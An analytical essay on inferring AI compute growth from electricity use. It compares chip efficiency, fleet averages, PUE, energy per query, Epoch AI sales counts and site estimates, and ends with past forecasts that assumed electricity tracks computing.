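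Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 accounts for most of the AI compute Nvidia now sells. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit operations, so a B300 counts as 2.5 of them, but with 4-bit numbers it can do 7.6 times as many operations per second as an H100 with 8-bit ones. The 8-bit measure is still better for comparing years, because Epoch AI understands that major developers widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. It will understate the growth of useful capacity if developers move most of their work to 4 bits.

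Some ratings are also uncertain. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) list published 16-bit figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. They found no 8-bit figure for the 910B's successor, the 910C, and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit figure.

### New chips and all chips in use

Electricity goes to every chip in use, including old ones. The efficiency of the whole fleet is an average over the generations, weighted by power capacity:

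Fleet efficiency = sum of (power capacity × efficiency) for each generation / total power capacity

Suppose that new chips become 35% more efficient every year and that owners retire each chip after five years. The owners buy 1 GW of chips a year for a long time, double their purchases three years in a row, and then hold purchases at 8 GW a year. The table sets the efficiency of new chips in year 0 at 100 and assumes that all chips run equally hard.

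| Year | Bought (GW) | In use (GW) | Efficiency of new chips | Efficiency of all chips | Growth, all chips | All chips as share of new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 60 | 35% | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 135 | 90 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 182 | 136 | 52% | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 246 | 196 | 44% | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 23 | 332 | 249 | 27% | 75% |
| 5 | 8 | 30 | 448 | 307 | 23% | 68% |
| 6 | 8 | 36 | 605 | 383 | 25% | 63% |
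| 7 | 8 | 40 | 817 | 490 | 28% | 60% |
| 8 | 8 | 40 | 1,103 | 661 | 35% | 60% |

While chip purchases are accelerating, new chips quickly outnumber old ones and the fleet's efficiency improves faster than that of new chips. When purchases level off, the average chip gets older and the fleet improves more slowly, at 23–28% a year, even though new chips are improving as fast as before. If purchases grow at a steady rate for long enough, the fleet improves at the same rate as new chips but stays behind them, by about one year if purchases grow 50% a year.

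The fleet can match the efficiency of new chips only if new chips stop improving and owners retire all the older ones. Retiring chips earlier narrows the gap, but not by much during a boom. Shortening their lifetime from five years to three would raise the fleet's efficiency in year 3 by 8%, compared with 27% if purchases were constant, as in year 0.

Chip efficiency improves in jumps, when a new generation arrives. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures give the number of H100-equivalents sold and the rated power of the chips. Dividing the first by the second gives the average efficiency of the chips sold. For an H100, the result is 1.43 H100-equivalents per kilowatt.

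| Period | Chips sold in the period (H100-equivalents per kW) | All chips sold since the start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| January–September 2024 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| October 2024 – end of 2025 (rough) | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The efficiency of newly sold chips rose by 48% in 2023, when the H100 replaced the A100, and then hardly changed for nine months. Nvidia was still selling mostly H100s and the closely related H200, along with the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market that scores only 0.37. Google's TPU v6e, which scores 2.4, had barely started shipping. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, but Nvidia and Google chips alone also show no improvement, scoring 1.19 for those nine months. Meanwhile, the efficiency of the whole fleet almost caught up with that of newly sold chips.

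The last row uses Epoch AI's totals of over 15 million H100-equivalents and over 10 GW of chips, which are too rounded for a precise result. If the chips were rated at 11 GW, the fleet's average would be 1.4 H100-equivalents per kilowatt instead of 1.5. Based on the rounded totals, the average rose by 28% between September 2024 and the end of 2025, or about 21% a year. Accounting for retired chips would change this growth little, because removing every chip sold in 2022 would raise the September 2024 average by only 3%.

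Estimates for OpenAI suggest a faster improvement. Epoch AI found that each year the company's power capacity tripled and its compute grew about fourfold, so its compute per watt rose by about a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* derives the compute figures from the power figures by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI adds each year matches Nvidia's sales that year. The calculation uses the power of whole servers, so it includes the savings in the newer racks. Like the table, it relies on chip specifications, so it is not an independent measurement.

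A reasonable estimate is therefore that 8-bit computing per kilowatt-hour has grown by 20–33% a year across all AI chips in recent years. The usual estimate of 40% is probably too high.

The available figures for 2026 show that chips are more powerful, but not how much electricity they need. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Shipments rose by about 65% from the previous quarter and their total compute doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about a fifth more powerful. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Epoch AI thinks a lull between generations may be one reason for signs of slower growth in new compute.

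### When memory or networking is the limit

Peak arithmetic can rise faster than useful work because a chip also has to fetch the numbers it calculates with. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it needs to do about 590 operations on each byte to reach its peak speed. When a language model produces text for one user, the chip reads each of the model's parameters once per token (a word or part of a word) and does about two operations with it. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, so the chip reaches only about 0.3% of its peak.

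Operators get around this by batching, or answering many users at once with the same parameters. With 100 users the chip does 200 operations per byte, about a third of its peak, and with about 300 it could in principle reach the peak. Long conversations make the peak harder to reach because the chip has to read separate data for each user.

If a new chip doubled the arithmetic per watt but not the memory speed, a job that spent all its time waiting for memory would gain nothing. A job that spent half its time on arithmetic and half on memory would take 75% as long, so its work per kilowatt-hour would rise by a third instead of doubling. Faster arithmetic also would not shorten the time that chips in large training runs spend exchanging data. Spencer and Singh note that memory access and data movement account for a growing share of the energy AI systems use.

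Peak arithmetic speed can be a misleading measure of a chip's performance. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules, so the chip counts as 0.15 of an H100. But it can read about 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, more than an H100, and can generate text faster than an H100 for small numbers of users.

Capacity for some kinds of useful work has recently grown faster than peak arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. According to Spencer and Singh, memory in the leading GPU systems was under 150 gigabytes in 2023 and is planned to reach 1,000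 or more by 2027. Compute measured in H100-equivalents can therefore overstate or understate useful work.

### The small effect of PUE

Better cooling and power equipment added little to these gains. The world's average PUE fell from 1.41 to 1.38 in 2025, which gave computing equipment only about 2% more of each kilowatt-hour, after a gain of 1.4% the year before. About a quarter of the 2025 improvement came from computing shifting towards hyperscale sites, and the rest from lower PUEs at each type of site. At hyperscale sites, PUE fell only from 1.14 to 1.13, a gain of 0.9%, and AI data centres are probably closer to hyperscale sites than to the average.

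If every data centre in the world eliminated all its overhead, computing per kilowatt-hour would see a one-time rise of 38%, about as much as leading chips have typically gained in a year. Operators cannot lower PUE quickly, because much of it depends on the cooling system and climate they chose when they built the site.

### Energy per query

Reports on the energy AI uses to answer a question show much larger efficiency gains. Google reported that the energy for a typical prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. Spencer and Singh estimate that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

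These figures measure energy per answer, not operations per kilowatt-hour. If a developer switches to a model that needs half as many operations for an equally good answer, energy per answer halves, but the chips still do the same number of operations per kilowatt-hour. Even if Google's chips had become 40% more efficient that year, better software, smaller models and fuller use of the machines would have had to account for the remaining factor of about 24 in the 33-fold gain. Applying the whole gain to the IEA's 50% growth in electricity use would therefore give a misleading 50-fold growth in AI compute in a year.

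*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of gains in software efficiency, which imply that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three to four each year. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen faster, because it also reflects competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

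Energy per query also depends heavily on the query. Google gives 0.24 Wh for its median text prompt, and OpenAI gives 0.34 Wh for an average one. Ostrovsky estimates around 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including some of the energy used to develop the model. In Spencer and Singh's comparison, GPUs use 0.05 Wh for a short text from a medium-sized model and 50 Wh for a task by an agent that reasons at length, a thousand times as much. Mytton points out that an agent can turn one request into many model calls, searches and checks, so a figure for a single prompt leaves out most of the energy used in the steps that follow.

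Spencer and Singh use energy per query to estimate how much electricity chatbots could need. They assume 10 billion queries a day, comparable to all the world's internet searches, and a generous 1 Wh for each:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 = 3.65 TWh a year

That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres used in 2025, and about 2.4% of the roughly 150 TWh used by AI-focused sites. The other 97% or so of those sites' electricity must have gone to other work, such as training, experiments, images, video, agents, and the recommendation systems behind adverts and social media. Spencer and Singh note that none of the companies that publish per-query figures has given a comparable breakdown of how it will use its planned capacity.

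Agents could quickly raise the total. If a tenth of those 10 billion daily queries became agent tasks at 50 Wh each, those tasks would use about 18 TWh a year, five times as much as the original 10 billion queries. The 50 Wh figure covers only the GPUs, but it comes from openly available models running without the optimisations that large companies use, so it may be too high for commercial services.

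## Inferring compute growth from electricity growth

The usual way to get from electricity to compute is to multiply two growth factors. Written out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Electricity use by AI data centres grew by a factor E.
2. The computing that AI chips can do per kilowatt-hour, averaged over all chips in use, grew by a factor H.
3. The chips' capacity factor (the average power they draw divided by their rated power) stayed the same, and so did the share of the sites' electricity that reaches them.
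4. Therefore AI compute grew by E × H.

The conclusion follows from an identity. Installed compute divided by hardware efficiency is the rated power of the chips. Multiplying that by the capacity factor and the hours in a year gives the electricity the chips use, and dividing by their share gives the electricity the whole sites use. Solving for compute:

Installed compute = electricity consumption × share reaching the chips × hardware efficiency / (capacity factor × hours)

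The number of hours in a year hardly changes, so between two years:

Growth in installed compute = E × H × growth in share / growth in capacity factor

If premise 3 is true, the last two terms equal 1 and only E × H remains. Because electricity consumption covers a whole year, E × H is the growth in average installed compute from one year to the next, which can differ from growth between one December and the next.

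The work that chips actually do depends on their utilisation as well:

Growth in work done = E × H × growth in share × growth in utilisation / growth in capacity factor

Capacity factor rises proportionally less than utilisation because an idle server still draws power. If the two rose in proportion, E × H would give the growth in work done even when it was wrong for installed compute. Suppose the owners of a fixed fleet of H100 servers raise utilisation from 40% to 50%. Under LBNL's formula, average power rises from 40% to 45% of the rating. Electricity use grows by 12.5%, work done by 25% and installed compute not at all, so E × H (1.125) is wrong for both work done and installed compute. E × H is right for both only if the owners run their chips in the same way in both years.

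The IEA's figure of 50% growth in electricity use in 2025 gives E = 1.5. If hardware efficiency improved by the usual 30–40% a year, AI compute grew by a factor of 1.95 to 2.1. If the efficiency of all chips in use improved by the lower range of 20–33%, the factor is 1.8 to 2.0. In both cases, AI compute would have roughly doubled.

The IEA calculates its figure from server numbers and assumed loads. If it held those loads constant, the capacity factor is constant by assumption, which satisfies premise 3. The premise has to be checked much more carefully for metered electricity, such as Ireland's.

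### Epoch AI's count of chips

Growth by direct count was faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the compute of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents, about three times the total a year earlier. (The total of over 15 million that The Decoder reported in January came from a database with only partial data for the last quarter, so the difference between the two totals is not growth.)

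Adding up the rows of Epoch AI's sales database gives the compute and the rated power of the same chips.

| Date | Compute sold since 2022 (million H100-equivalents) | Rated power of those chips (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| September 2024 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| September 2025 | 16.5 | 10.9 |

In the year to September 2025, compute grew 3.3-fold and rated power 2.7-fold. Compute per watt therefore rose by about 25%, which is within the range used above. The count and the inference thus give roughly the same value for H but different values for E. The chips' rated power grew by 165% in a year when, according to the IEA, AI electricity use grew by 50%.

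Epoch AI's published growth rates measure different things. A trend fitted to quarterly sales of compute since 2022 gives 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the rush for H100s in 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock can grow faster than sales for a while after such a rush, because each quarter's sales are large compared with the stock from earlier years. The most recent figure, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute over a year. If the stock grew at that rate from September 2025, it reached about 43 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, though Epoch AI gives no such total alongside the growth rate.

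The count is also uncertain. Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment figures, and least confident about Amazon. But Amazon's chips made up only 9% of the compute in September 2025, so halving the estimate for Amazon would lower the total by less than 5%. Errors in the count alone could reduce the growth from 3.3-fold to twofold only if Epoch AI had overestimated the 2025 stock by two-thirds and got 2024 right.

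### Testing explanations for the gap

The table applies possible corrections one after another, starting from growth of 2.9 in the year-end stock and the inferred factor of 2.0.

| Correction | Growth by counting chips | Growth inferred from electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Yearly averages instead of year-end totals | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Chips start work one quarter after sale | 3.7 | 2.0 |
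| Efficiency growth of 20%, from the chip count, instead of 35% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| A larger share of electricity reaches the chips | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| AI electricity grew by 85% instead of 50% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

**Averages and delays.** Comparing each year's electricity with that year's average stock, instead of the stock in December, widens the gap. The stock grew 4.4-fold during 2024 and 2.9-fold during 2025, so its yearly average grew by a factor between the two, 3.4. A constant delay between sale and first use widens the gap further, because it moves the comparison back into the period of faster growth. A delay would narrow the gap only if it became longer over time.

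**Efficiency.** If E was 1.5, H would have to be about 2.5 to produce growth of 3.7, and no plausible mix of chips gives that. Even Nvidia's B300 does only 26% more 8-bit operations per joule than the H100, and chips of both generations were still running in 2025. The yearly averages in the chip count give an H of about 1.2. Newer servers help slightly, because a larger share of their power goes to the GPUs. Blackwell chips made up about 15% of the rated power running on average in 2025, which raised the GPUs' overall share by roughly 3%. Lower PUE adds another 1–2%.

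**Number formats** have almost no effect as long as the count uses 8-bit ratings throughout. Most chips have the same relative speeds at 16 bits, and the main exceptions, such as Google's old TPU v4, were a tiny part of the total by 2024. Counting Nvidia's Blackwell chips at their 4-bit speed would raise growth in the year to September 2025 from 3.3 to about 4.9 and widen the gap.

**The IEA's growth rate may be too low**, but total data-centre consumption limits by how much. All data centres used 69 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If AI-focused sites accounted for the whole increase and used 150 TWh in 2025, their consumption grew by 85%, from 81 TWh in 2024. This is about Gartner's growth rate for AI-optimised servers. A higher rate would require that other data centres used less electricity than the year before, or that AI-focused sites used well below 150 TWh in 2025. Even at 85%, the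 inferred growth in compute is only 2.3-fold.

A factor of about 1.6 remains, and differences in definitions probably account for most of it. The IEA tries to cover every accelerated server, including old and small ones that Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI also lists no rated power for a million early Amazon chips. If most of the electricity in the IEA's figure for 2024 went to machines outside Epoch AI's count, the two groups' percentage growth could differ greatly.

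The electricity use of the counted chips can be estimated separately. With a delay of one quarter, their total rated power averaged 2.3 GW in 2024 and 7.2 GW in 2025. Their servers were rated at about 1.53 times as much, or 3.5 and 11 GW. The table uses an assumed average draw of half the servers' rated power, slightly more than LBNL's assumptions imply for an H100 server.

| Electricity consumption (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
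|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerated servers (IEA, with 2025 derived) | 62 | 95 | 33 |
| Servers with chips in Epoch AI's count (derived) | 15 | 48 | 33 |
| Difference | 47 | 47 | 0 |

The exact match in the last column is luck, since the counted servers would have added 26 TWh at 40% of rated power and 39 TWh at 60%. Even so, the two methods give reasonably similar estimates of how much electricity use new AI servers added in 2025. The main difference is in their estimates of how much accelerated servers were using before, which were 62 TWh and 15 TWh. An increase of 33 TWh is 53% of the first figure but more than 200% of the second.

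Real machines probably did not use all of the remaining 47 TWh. At half load, that would take nearly 11 GW of servers, more than Epoch AI's count implies for all the chips sold from 2022 to 2024. Some of the 47 TWh is probably an overestimate from IDC's older shipment data, and some may have been used by chips that Epoch AI missed. Epoch AI's data cover AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In early 2024, these companies accounted for about a quarter of the compute sold in the data. If their share was the same before then, counted growth in the yearly average would fall from 3.4 to 3.1. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal.

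The 47 TWh has much the same effect on the compute estimate whether it is old hardware or a modelling error. A large constant amount lowers the percentage growth of the total, so E × H underestimates the growth of the chips that provide nearly all of the compute.

The distortion should shrink as new chips make up more of the total. Gartner forecasts that electricity use by AI-optimised servers will grow another 84% in 2026. With efficiency gains of 20–33%, that implies compute will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, much closer to Epoch AI's latest figure of 2.6. However, Gartner's figure is only a forecast and would be hard to reach.

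### Chips waiting for power

A chip in a warehouse adds to the count of chips sold but uses no electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it was short of buildings with power. If that became more common during 2025, premise 3 would fail for the stock of chips sold, because their average capacity factor would fall. E × H would then underestimate the growth in compute that companies own.

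There is little evidence on the size of this stock. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if the typical delay between sale and use was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. On these estimates, 20–40% of the compute sold was not yet in use. Most of those chips were probably in transit or being installed, and the estimates do not show how many lacked power.

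The delay between the sale of compute and its use affects growth only if the delay changes. If it doubled from one quarter in 2024 to two quarters in 2025, the average amount of running compute rose from 2.7 to 7.4 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7. That would account for about half of the gap between the growth counted from sales and the growth inferred from electricity use. To account for the whole gap, an average of nearly 60% of the compute sold would have to have been unused during 2025, up from 30% the year before.

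There is some evidence that the delay became shorter. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money. By late 2025 it said this took weeks. CoreWeave's experience may not be typical. It also need not conflict with Nadella's, because a company can install servers quickly once it has a finished building with power, but can't install them while it is still waiting for a grid connection.

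A backlog also affects later years. When a delayed site finally gets its power, the chips in stock start to use electricity without anyone buying more. The rise in electricity use then shows that running compute has grown, but not that chip sales have risen.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Premises 2 and 3 use global averages, but compute per watt varies widely between sites. Huawei, the largest Chinese developer of AI chips, has a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's Memphis site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 MW of IT power at the end of November 2026.

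| Site | Compute (H100-equivalents) | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,184 |

Horinger has 14% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5% of its compute, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much peak computing from each megawatt. If the errors in the two power estimates are independent and each is within a factor of 1.4, the true ratio is probably between 1.6 and 4. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's, because the comparison dates from earlier in November, before Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger had 18% of the power at that time, which gives about the same ratio.

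Most of the difference comes from the chips. The Ascend 910C, the better of the two chips at Horinger, provides about 1.1 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of rated power, compared with 2.1 for Nvidia's chip in a GB200 rack. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency to US export controls. The rest of the difference could come from less efficient servers or from empty racks. Epoch AI lowers its chip count because racks in the area are reportedly about 76% occupied, so some of the 170 MW may be capacity that no server uses yet.

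Electricity growth can also lead to an overestimate of compute growth, as Epoch AI's projection for Horinger shows. Epoch AI expects the site's IT power to grow 2.1-fold by early 2028, to 351 MW, but its compute to grow only 1.7-fold, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The new building will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which at 8-bit precision would provide less compute per megawatt of IT power than the chips already there. Multiplying the growth in power by a worldwide efficiency gain of 20–33% a year would give compute growth of about 2.7- to 3.1-fold.

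Differences in efficiency between countries affect the world total only if the mix of countries changes. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If all the compute in China were as inefficient as Horinger and all the rest as efficient as Colossus 2, China would use about 22% of the power for its 10% of the compute. If its share of the power then rose by five percentage points in a year, average compute per watt worldwide would fall by about 3%, which is small compared with the other errors. But comparing the two countries' compute using electricity alone could give a result that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

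### Compute stated in gigawatts

AI companies often state their computing capacity in gigawatts. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published such figures for several years, though its figure for 2025 was an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into compute.

| End of | Power capacity (GW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per GW |
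|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 0.52 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 0.64 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 0.92 million |

Over the two years, power capacity grew 9.5-fold and compute about 17-fold, so treating gigawatts as a measure of compute would miss almost half of the growth. Compute per gigawatt also rose unevenly, by 25% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 and H200 mainly in the second year.

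How much compute a gigawatt provides depends on the equipment. The next table uses Epoch AI's figures for the power of each chip's server, with a 14% allowance for network switches and other IT equipment. Epoch AI's figure for Amazon's Trainium2 is less certain because Amazon has not published the power specifications.

| Equipment | Million H100-equivalents per GW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.34 |
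| Nvidia H100 | 0.69 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.75 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.14 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.21 |

A gigawatt can therefore correspond to 3.6 times as much compute in one fleet as in another. Differences between companies at the same date are usually smaller. According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI, because Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet.

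OpenAI also did not specify whether its gigawatt figures meant IT power or the power of whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI puts the chance that it meant IT power at 90%, partly because whole-site figures would imply a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The figures probably exclude the capacity that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25%. Rounding makes growth in the early years uncertain. The true value behind 0.2 GW could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so power capacity may have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024.

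Epoch AI checked its conversion against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing this spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate, but 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the power-based estimate. These figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025, no faster than its power capacity. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is not strong evidence against the efficiency gain, but the spending figures don't independently support fourfold growth.

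Records for single data centres show a similar difference between growth in compute and growth in power. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (a factor of 3.3 a year), while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months (a factor of 2.3 a year). Compute per watt at the leading sites has therefore risen by about 43% a year, faster than in the world's fleet as a whole, because owners fill record-breaking sites with new chips.

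### A corrected conversion

Since the IEA's data and the chip count agree better on the increase in AI electricity use than on its earlier level, it is safer to convert the added terawatt-hours than the percentage:

Added compute = added electricity / (hours × capacity factor) × compute per GW of new capacity

Growth factor = 1 + added compute / compute running in the previous year

AI-focused data centres used about 50 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an extra 5.7 GW on average. At a capacity factor of 65%, that takes 8.8 GW of additional capacity. The chips added between the two years provide about 1.5 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of rated power. A site needs about 2.3 watts for each watt of chips, so a gigawatt of site capacity holds about 0.65 million H100-equivalents. The added compute comes to 5.7 million. With a one-quarter delay, the stock running on average in 2024 was 2.7 million,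 which gives:

Growth factor = 1 + 5.7 / 2.7 = 3.1

| Input | Central value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Added electricity (TWh) | 50 | 41–65 |
| Capacity factor | 65% | 50–80% |
| Compute per GW of site capacity (million H100-equivalents) | 0.65 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Compute running in 2024 (million H100-equivalents) | 2.7 | 2.0–3.5 |

The lower value for added electricity assumes that other data centres grew by 9%, and the upper value is Gartner's increase, including a share of cooling. The range for running compute allows for shorter or longer delays and for some chips missing from the count. If the four errors are independent, the growth factor is between about 2.4 and 4.3.

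The corrected result is closer to the chip count's 3.7 than to the original 2.0, but it does not independently confirm the count, because the figures for the compute running in 2024 and the efficiency of the new chips both come from Epoch AI's sales data. The only outside evidence is the added electricity, which supports an addition of several million H100-equivalents in 2025. An analyst who knows the percentage growth in electricity but has no count of the existing chips can still calculate E × H, but should treat the result as a low estimate for a period like 2025.

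## Past periods in which computing and electricity diverged

Electricity use tracked computing far less closely in the 2010s than in 2025. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the work done by the world's data centres had grown several times over since 2010, while their electricity use had hardly increased. Koomey summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

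| | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 194 to 205 TWh (+6%) |
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | +30% |
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Data-centre internet traffic | 11 times as much |
| Average PUE | −25% |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The number of instances grew by 550% in the period to 2018, while electricity use grew by 6%. An estimate that assumed computing grew in step with electricity would have been too low by a factor of about six for 2018.

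Multiplying electricity growth by efficiency growth gets much closer. Koomey reports that the electricity servers need per unit of computing fell to a quarter of its earlier level, which gives growth of 1.06 × 4, or 4.2-fold. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, report that the peak efficiency of computers has doubled every 2.6 years since 2000. Using that rate instead gives 8.9-fold growth. The test is loose because an instance from 2018 may do more arithmetic than one from 2010. But nearly all of the growth in both results comes from the efficiency figure, since electricity use grew only by a factor of 1.06.

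Researchers disagree about whether data centres' electricity use plateaued. An older version of Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives two estimates for 2020, 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann's. Mytton considers both sources credible. But even if electricity use had doubled between 2010 and 2018, electricity per instance would still have fallen by over two-thirds.

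### Where the savings came from

Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, attribute the plateau to more efficient equipment, virtualisation, and the move from small server rooms to large cloud sites. Koomey's figures give a rough idea of how much each contributed. Each server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010, because of virtualisation and faster processors. The lower PUE allowed a third more computing equipment to run on the same electricity. Together these would have cut electricity per instance by a factor of 6.7, but IT equipment used about 9% more electricity per server, so the actual factor was 6.1.

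Virtualisation saves electricity because an idle server still draws a lot of power. *Data center growth in the United States* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two servers that each run at 10% utilisation. One server can do the work of both at 25% utilisation, including five percentage points for the software that manages the sharing. In the paper's model, a typical two-processor server in 2010 drew 216 W when idle and 365 W at full load. The two servers would draw 462 W together and the single server 253 W, a saving of 45%.

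Manufacturers also reduced idle power. Shehabi and colleagues projected that it would fall to 149 W by 2020, with no change in the maximum.

Large sites ran their servers harder and cooled them more efficiently. In 2010, hyperscale sites had a utilisation of 40% and a PUE of 1.25, while companies' own data centres had a utilisation of 10% and a PUE of up to 2.6. Utilisation within each type of site rose only modestly over the decade, reaching 50% at hyperscale sites and 15% at companies' own data centres. Average utilisation across all sites still doubled, mostly because so much computing moved to the large sites.

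These changes contradict the assumption that capacity factor and the share of electricity reaching the chips stay constant. The table shows the effect for a two-processor server in the United States.

| | 2010 | 2020 (projected) | Work per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PUE | 1.9 | 1.51 | × 1.26 |
| Average utilisation | 14% | 28% | × 2.0 |
| Average power | 238 W | 213 W | × 1.12 |
| Combined | | | × 2.8 |

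Operators could therefore get 2.8 times as much work from each kilowatt-hour before counting any improvement in the processors. An efficiency estimate based on chip specifications would have missed this gain. Shehabi and colleagues also modelled a decade in which processors got faster but operating practices stayed as they were in 2010. In that scenario, US data centres would have needed about 170 TWh in 2020 instead of 73.

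### Forecasts that assumed electricity follows computing

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article, which estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. According to RMI, the energy research organisation that published the exchanges, Huber and Mills claimed that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and would use 50% in 2008.

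Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) used measured data to cut Mills's starting estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of the US total. Their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, responds to the longer report behind the article. According to LBNL's *Energy End-Use Forecasting* page, all US office equipment, online or not, used about 2%, and the explosive growth Mills alleged "simply does not show up in the data".

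The forecast for 2008 was wrong by more than a factor of ten. Data centres used 1.5% of US electricity in 2006, and adding all office equipment probably brings the total to around 3.5%. Most of the error came from the starting figure. Huber and Mills expected the internet's share to grow about sixfold in ten years, which would have given 6% from a base of 1%.

Their figure of half a pound of coal per megabyte would soon have implied an impossible amount of electricity. A pound of coal generates roughly one kilowatt-hour, so the figure is equivalent to about 500 kWh per gigabyte. At that rate, the 320 billion gigabytes that fixed networks carried in 2010 would have required about eight times as much electricity as the whole world used that year.

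Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, did allow for efficiency gains. Their formula for data centres was:

This year's electricity = last year's electricity × growth in traffic × (1 − efficiency gain)

The scenarios combined expected traffic growth of about 25% a year with efficiency improvements of 5%, 10% or 15% a year until 2022, and 5% a year in every scenario from then on. Replacing the expected traffic growth in the formula with the actual 11-fold growth tests only the efficiency assumptions.

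| Scenario | Efficiency gain before 2022 | Formula's result for 2018 (TWh) | Forecast for 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 15% | 570 | 1,140 |
| Expected | 10% | 930 | 2,970 |
| Worst | 5% | 1,450 | 7,900 |

Masanet's group estimated 205 TWh for 2018, which makes the worst-case projection seven times too high and even the best case almost three times too high. Electricity per unit of traffic had fallen by about 25% a year. Mytton says that projecting consumption from past energy intensity is a common error, and that the power network equipment uses depends on the number and speed of its ports, not on how much data passes through them.

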